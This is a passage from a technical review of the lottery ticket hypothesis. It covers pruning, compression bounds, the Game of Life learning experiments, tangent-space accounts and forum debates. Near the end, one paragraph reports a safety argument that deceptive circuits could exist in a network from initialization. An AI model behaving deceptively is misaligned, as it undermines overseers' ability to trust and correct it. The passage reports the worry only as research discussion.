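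Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for language models with a billion parameters, and the bounds tighten as the models grow. Larger models also take fewer bits to encode at a given loss, although the receiver needs more computation to decode them. Frankle and Carbin suggested in 2018 that larger networks might contain simpler representations. The new result fits that suggestion, but the simple representation here is a record of training choices and involves no mask.

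Most of these guarantees apply only to the compressed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that they may not hold for the original network, and Qiu and colleagues' bound covers only the student, not the teacher. However, Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) extended Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization*.

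### What can a wide trained network lose?

The bounds above take a compressed network as given. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, asked when a good compressed version must exist. For fully connected networks, they proved that sufficiently wide layers can lose any chosen share of their weights with little change in the output. Their procedure resembles Optimal Brain Damage with added randomness:

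1. For each weight w in a layer, consider a random replacement that equals w/p with probability p and zero otherwise.
2. Calculate how much the replacement would change the loss on average. The average replacement is w itself, so the first-order effect cancels and only the curvature matters.
3. Replace the weight with the smallest average change, and repeat until about 99% of the layer's weights have had their turn.

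About a fraction p of the weights survive. The resulting networks are good on average, so at least one is good. Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, the method works even when the loss is not at a minimum, so the network does not have to be retrained between rounds of pruning.

The theorem assumes limits on the size of the inputs and weights and on the steepness of the activation function. The compressed network also needs an extra step to cap the length of some layers' outputs. The most restrictive condition is on the network's shape, because in the simplest case a layer must have far more inputs than outputs. El Cheairi and colleagues measured the relevant constants in TinyBERT, a small language model. With these constants and a density of about 11%, their formula requires roughly 24,000 inputs per output, multiplied by a factor that depends on the allowed error. The first layer of LeNet-300-100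 has 2.6 inputs per output. A layer can also qualify if it feeds a hidden layer much wider than the one after it, but then the following layer must stay unpruned.

El Cheairi and colleagues distinguish their result from the lottery ticket hypothesis because their result concerns a network that has already been trained. It does not imply that the weights left after pruning could have been trained alone.

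The theorem does not explain generalisation either, because it makes no assumption about the data and so applies equally to a wide network that has memorised random labels. At a fixed density, a wider network also keeps more weights, which makes its description longer and the basic bound worse.

### Compressible, trainable or more accurate?

A trained network can be compressible even when its compressed version can't be trained from the start, as with ResNet-50 in the rewinding experiments. Description-length bounds concern only the finished network, so we can't use them to tell whether it could have been trained in sparse form.

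A sparse network can train well without being more accurate than the dense one. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found subnetworks with 10% of the weights that, when trained from their original values, came within 1.15 percentage points of the full network's accuracy but did not exceed it.

A sparse network can fit its training data and still learn nothing useful. In *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) proved that, in their model, pruning before training does no harm if the fraction of weights removed is below a certain threshold, and that the guarantee on test error improves as that fraction rises. But they also proved that, at some heavier level of pruning, gradient descent still drives the training loss towards zero by memorising noise, while test accuracy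 is no better than guessing.

### Why pruning can raise test accuracy

Since the early 1990s, researchers have usually said that pruning can improve accuracy because a smaller network has less room to overfit. Jin, Carbin and colleagues tested this explanation on five image classifiers in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022). They used IMP with learning rate rewinding, so a network pruned over many rounds trained for much longer than an ordinary dense network. To separate the effects of size and longer training, they also trained dense networks for the same number of epochs, with the same learning-rate restarts, but removed no weights.

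On the standard datasets, these dense networks matched or beat the best pruned ones. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the two were indistinguishable at every density above 1%, so the gain did not require a smaller network. At the sparsity with the best accuracy, the pruned networks also fitted the training data at least as well as an ordinary dense network did, whereas the overfitting explanation predicts a worse fit. The largest improvements came on examples that were hard for the network early in training.

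The results changed when Jin and colleagues gave some training images random labels. With 15%, 30% and 60% of the labels wrong, pruning improved VGG-16's test accuracy by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 points. Long training without pruning now did worse than pruning in 9 of 13 tests. The pruned networks did better because they fitted the correct labels and left many of the wrong ones unlearned. Narrower dense networks came within 2.1 points of the pruned ones, so this benefit seems to come from having fewer weights, regardless of which ones are kept. On clean data, narrower networks mostly did worse than pruned ones.

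Pruning therefore helps by improving optimization when the labels are clean, and by limiting what the network can memorize (regularization) when many labels are wrong. This explanation is convincing for networks that keep their trained weights, but it may not explain the gains that Frankle and Carbin reported. They reset each ticket's weights to their initial values and trained it for no longer than the dense network, so extra training during pruning could help a ticket only by affecting which weights were kept.

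Regularization is a more plausible cause there, since the LeNet tickets were still up to 0.35 points more accurate when nearly all the networks had reached 100% training accuracy. But its effect would have to add to that of other regularizers, because pruning also helped when Frankle and Carbin trained their convolutional networks with dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random neurons at each step. Dropout raised the dense networks' accuracy by 2.1 to 3.0 points, and pruning then added up to another 2.3 points for Conv-2, 4.6 for Conv-4 and 4.7 for Conv-6. Repeating Jin and colleagues' label-noise experiment with weights reset to step 0, and with new random weights as a control, would show how much of the tickets' gain comes from having fewer weights and how much from the original values.

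## Does the effect explain why large networks train well?

A sparse network often fails unless it has the right starting weights, yet a dense network trains well from almost any random draw. Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket conjecture in 2018 to explain this difference. They suggested that a dense network contains so many subnetworks that at least one is likely to start well, and that SGD "seeks out and trains" that one. Extra weights would then help because they give training more chances of a good start. They called the conjecture untested and left open whether a dense network needs a winning ticket to reach a given accuracy. Johannsen nonetheless presents the conjecture as part of the lottery ticket hypothesis.

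### More neurons, more chances

The number of subnetworks grows very fast with width. A layer of 20 neurons contains 184,756 sets of ten neurons, and a layer of 40 contains about 848 million. The number of possible masks grows faster still, because doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the weights between them, which raises the number of masks to the fourth power.

*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) describes a case where a good start is easy to recognize. The data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and opposite quadrants belong to the same class. A network with one hidden layer needs at least four neurons, and it starts well if each quadrant has at least one neuron pointing into it. If a random neuron is equally likely to point into any quadrant, four neurons cover all the quadrants 9% of the time, and ten cover them 78% of the time.

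The same example shows why counting subnetworks exaggerates the benefit of width. Ten neurons contain 210 sets of four, and all of these sets fail in 22% of draws. If each set had an independent 9% chance of success, they would all fail in only about one draw in a billion. They fail together much more often because they share neurons. When no neuron points into the upper left quadrant, for example, every set lacks such a neuron.

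### What existence leaves out

Even if wide networks almost always contain a well-initialized subnetwork, dense training might not rely on it. Kokotajlo and Daniel Filan discussed this on the AI Alignment Forum, under Kokotajlo's question *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?* (2020). Kokotajlo had taken the hypothesis to mean that some subnetwork is already decent at the task, and that training reinforces it and dampens the rest. Filan replied that the experiments don't imply this. Kokotajlo pointed out that IMP finds the ticket by rewinding a trained subnetwork, so if the ticket and the trained subnetwork were unrelated, training would have to destroy the first and build the second in exactly the same place. Filan thought this does happen, because training is long and the ticket's weights change in response to other weights of similar size. He also noted that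 Frankle and Carbin's tickets perform badly before training, and that the subnetworks that do perform well untrained come from a different search, and Kokotajlo conceded the point.

A direct test of the conjecture would be to keep the initial weights of a LeNet ticket, redraw the other 96% of the dense network's weights, train the whole network and prune it again. If the conjecture is right, the new mask should largely match the old one. Accuracy would be less informative because, under the conjecture, another ticket can take over when one is damaged. For the same reason, the conjecture is hard to refute by damaging any particular subnetwork.

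The indirect evidence is mixed. When LeNet's winning tickets are trained alone, their weights end up closer to their values in the trained dense network than those of random subnetworks do. But Grosse and Backes found different tickets when they trained repeatedly from the same initial weights, so those weights don't determine which subnetwork becomes the winning ticket. Dense ResNets also train well from step 0 but very sparse IMP subnetworks don't, so either IMP misses the relevant tickets or the dense networks don't need them.

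The conjecture would also be weakened if dense training reached a solution unrelated to the ticket's. Paul and colleagues found an error barrier on the straight line between the dense solution and the first pruned one for two of their three datasets. In Bebchuk and Shavit's toy model, the ticket often built a feature in a different neuron than the dense network had. Neither result is decisive, since networks that work in much the same way can still have an error barrier between them.

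### Learning the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and all other cells are dead at the next step. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, chose this task because they could write down by hand a network with just 25 adjustable parameters that applies the rule perfectly. Any failure to learn at that size is therefore due to training rather than capacity.

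Only 3 of 64 random starts succeeded with the smallest network. With three times as many filters in each hidden layer, or 85 parameters, more than half did. Networks predicting two steps ahead needed four times the minimal width to succeed more than half the time, and for three or more steps even 24 times was not enough. When Springer and Kenyon took a start that had worked for the smallest network and flipped the sign of one random weight, training failed about 20% of the time.

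The conjecture predicts this pattern, but success rates don't show how the extra width helps. If the wider network were just three separate small ones, at least one would succeed 13% of the time, but the observed rate is much higher. The difference could come from overlapping tickets, since the filters can form a minimal network in 45 ways, or from filters that learn together and never act as a separate subnetwork. Minimal networks also succeeded far more often when about 38% of the cells in the training grids were live, so whether a start is lucky depends on the data too.

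Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, found that the minimal network can learn reliably without extra width. They suspected that the activation function made training hard, because a cell first comes alive and then dies again as the number of live neighbours rises, while max(z, 0) never falls as z rises. They replaced max(z, 0) with a quadratic, w₀ + w₁z + w₂z², whose coefficients the network learns, and the minimal network then succeeded in all 128 runs.

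The quadratic adds nine parameters, but these are not essential. Plain z² adds none and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, while max(z, 0) succeeded in none of 16. In this task, then, width compensates for an unsuitable activation function. It may still do so by providing lucky subnetworks, but the result weakens the general claim that networks need to be large because learning is a search among tickets.

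### A teacher with four patterns

Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, tested whether a pruned subnetwork really has luckier starting weights than a fresh one. The networks were restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to generate data like their training examples. Each hidden unit has a "pattern", a list of weights that connects it to the data. A teacher network with four random patterns generates the examples, and student networks try to recover the patterns. The experiment went as follows:

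1. Give student 0 eight random patterns, save a copy and train it.
2. Find the four patterns that are longest after training, and give their saved initial values to student B.
3. Give student A four new random patterns.
4. Train A and B on data from the teacher, and compare how closely their patterns match the teacher's as training proceeds.

Student B learned faster at first, but its lead eventually disappeared. Thériault attributes this to the noise in the training algorithm, which lets a student reach the same solution from any start if it trains for long enough. The patterns that learned fastest initially bore little resemblance to the teacher's, so their advantage did not come from starting near the answer. LeNet's winning weights also suggest this, since they moved further than the others. Thériault suggests that the shape of the loss around the starting point matters more than closeness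 to the answer.

The model also supports the idea that part of a large network can account for all of its performance. In the solution the theory favours, four of student 0's patterns match the teacher's one to one and the other four match none of them. But the theory also predicts that a student learns each matched pattern equally well however many units it has, so the spare units don't improve the final result. They might still make learning faster or more reliable, but the experiment doesn't test this because it compares A with B and not with student 0. It shows that some starts are luckier than others and that pruning can identify the lucky ones, but not that large networks train well because of them.

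### Small changes to every weight

A different account of large networks needs no special subnetwork. Wentworth, in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, starts from the observation that the weights of very wide networks change only slightly during training. If θ₀ is the list of initial weights and Δ is a small change to it, then

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in Δ, and the functions it produces for different values of Δ make up what Wentworth calls the parameter tangent space. Training then amounts to solving a system of linear equations, one for each training example. This system usually has many solutions when the network has far more weights than examples.

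Suppose that raising any one weight by 1 raises the output by 1. A single weight would have to move by 1 to produce that change, but 10,000 weights can produce it by moving 0.0001 each. Gradient descent spreads the change this way because all the weights have the same gradient. A linear model with a standard loss also has no bad minima where training can get stuck. Large networks would train easily for these reasons, whether or not they contained a winning ticket.

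This account explains dense training better than it explains tickets. In Pham and colleagues' infinite-width theory, which relies on the same approximation, random masks do as well as any others. The account also conflicts with the instability experiments on networks of ordinary size. If a network stayed where the linear approximation holds, its loss would be bowl-shaped, and the average of two good solutions would be good too. But when Frankle and colleagues averaged two copies of their larger dense networks trained from step 0, the result was no better than random guessing. So the weights of those networks must move too far for one linear approximation to cover all of training, although the approximation may hold better after the first few per cent of training.

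Wentworth also objected to the idea that some subnetwork already has the trained ability at initialization. Masking changes what the remaining neurons compute, so a subnetwork might recognize dogs when everything else is disconnected but contain no neuron that responds to dogs in the full network. Nothing would then lead SGD to strengthen it. Commenters replied that a useful combination of neurons would be enough. The objection is convincing against Kokotajlo's original picture, but less so against Frankle and Carbin's conjecture, which requires only that a subnetwork train well, not that it already work.

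### Double descent and sudden changes

On LessWrong, the conjecture attracted interest mainly because it seemed to explain other puzzles. One is double descent, in which a network's test error can fall as the network grows, rise near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then fall again. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review of the forum debate, quotes Evan Hubinger's guess that a network that can only just fit the data has to use all its capacity, while a larger one can use only its winning tickets. Hubinger called this speculation.

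Double descent can occur without lottery tickets, because it also occurs in linear regression. Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁, and the only training example has x₁ = 0.1 and, because of noise, y = 0.6. A model with one weight fits this example only if the weight is 6, when it should be 1. If we add an irrelevant feature with x₂ = 1 in this example, gradient descent from zero gives weights of about 0.06 and 0.59. On new examples with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error (ignoring noise) falls from 25 to 1.2. Both weights started at zero, so neither had a lucky start. The extra weight helped because it let the model fit the example with smaller weights.

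OpenAI's *Deep Double Descent* offers a similar intuition for neural networks. At the critical size, only one model fits the data, and fitting the noise ruins it. Larger networks can fit the data in many ways, and SGD tends to find a good one, though OpenAI left open why. Tickets could be part of the answer, but explaining the shape of the curve doesn't require them.

The other puzzle is why some abilities appear suddenly during training. A language model can learn to continue a repeated phrase with two attention components. One records which token came before each token, and the other uses that record to find what followed the current token last time. Neither is much use alone, so it is unclear how training builds both. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* suggests that a rough version of one may exist at random initialization, which makes the other slightly useful. Each then makes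 the other more useful, and their gradients grow together.

This is plausible, but the suddenness comes from the two parts depending on each other, not from a choice among many subnetworks. Suppose two weights both start at 0.0001 and their product must reach 1. Under gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error, the product takes 8.1 units of time to reach 0.1 and only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. This happens with a single pair of weights, where there are no subnetworks to choose among. The post also cautions that its explanations require the conjecture.

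Kokotajlo originally asked whether tickets imply that networks will keep improving as they grow. Abram Demski answered that this depends on how ticket quality varies. Larger networks would improve slowly if exceptionally good tickets are very rare, but would continue to make gains if the distribution of quality has many extreme values. Nobody has measured this distribution, and subnetworks overlap, so it is hard to say how many independent tickets a network holds.

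The forum was also interested in the conjecture for safety reasons. In a comment on the review, Wentworth noted that the tangent-space account still treats training as selecting a function available at the start rather than constructing one step by step. Demski had argued that on some versions of this view, circuits that behave deceptively could be present from the beginning. This worry depends on training being mostly selection, and that part of the conjecture lacks direct evidence.

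### Does the effect deserve its own theory?

Some researchers doubt that the effect is worth explaining for its own sake. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar group it with double descent and with grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. They argue that none of the three matters much in practice, so an explanation that covers only one of them may do no more than solve a puzzle. For lottery tickets, they point to the computation needed to find the mask, its sensitivity to training settings and the doubtful speed gains on current hardware. They also quote Frankle, who in 2023 advised against further research on tickets because other problems were more interesting.

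Frankle thought the original paper still held lessons about how to do science. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend using phenomena such as lottery tickets to test broad theories of deep learning. They also credit lottery tickets with influencing research on quantization and on fine-tuning methods that change only a few weights. This influence is hard to assess because the idea that some weights matter much more than others goes back at least to Optimal Brain Damage.

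Their advice fits the best results of the ticket literature. Researchers developed instability analysis to find out why IMP failed on larger networks, and used it to show that ordinary dense networks become stable early in training. Tickets also show that any theory in which random masks always do as well as IMP masks is wrong about real networks of moderate size.

*Iterative Magnitude Pruning Reduces Weight-Space Coupling* (2026) measures how much the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to the others. IMP reduced this coupling across several image classifiers, and comparisons with smaller unpruned networks suggest that having fewer weights is not the whole reason. As coupling fell, the Adam optimizer's updates came closer to those of a method that takes the coupling into account, which might help explain why sparse networks train well with Adam. Plain SGD's updates showed no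 such change, so the result is less relevant to the many ticket experiments that used SGD.

The case against a separate theory of tickets is strongest when they are treated as a practical method, because finding one still usually takes more compute than training the dense network. The case is weaker for the lottery ticket conjecture, which is about how ordinary dense networks learn. One could test the conjecture by redrawing the initial weights outside a LeNet ticket and checking whether training and pruning produce the same mask, which would take only a few short training runs.
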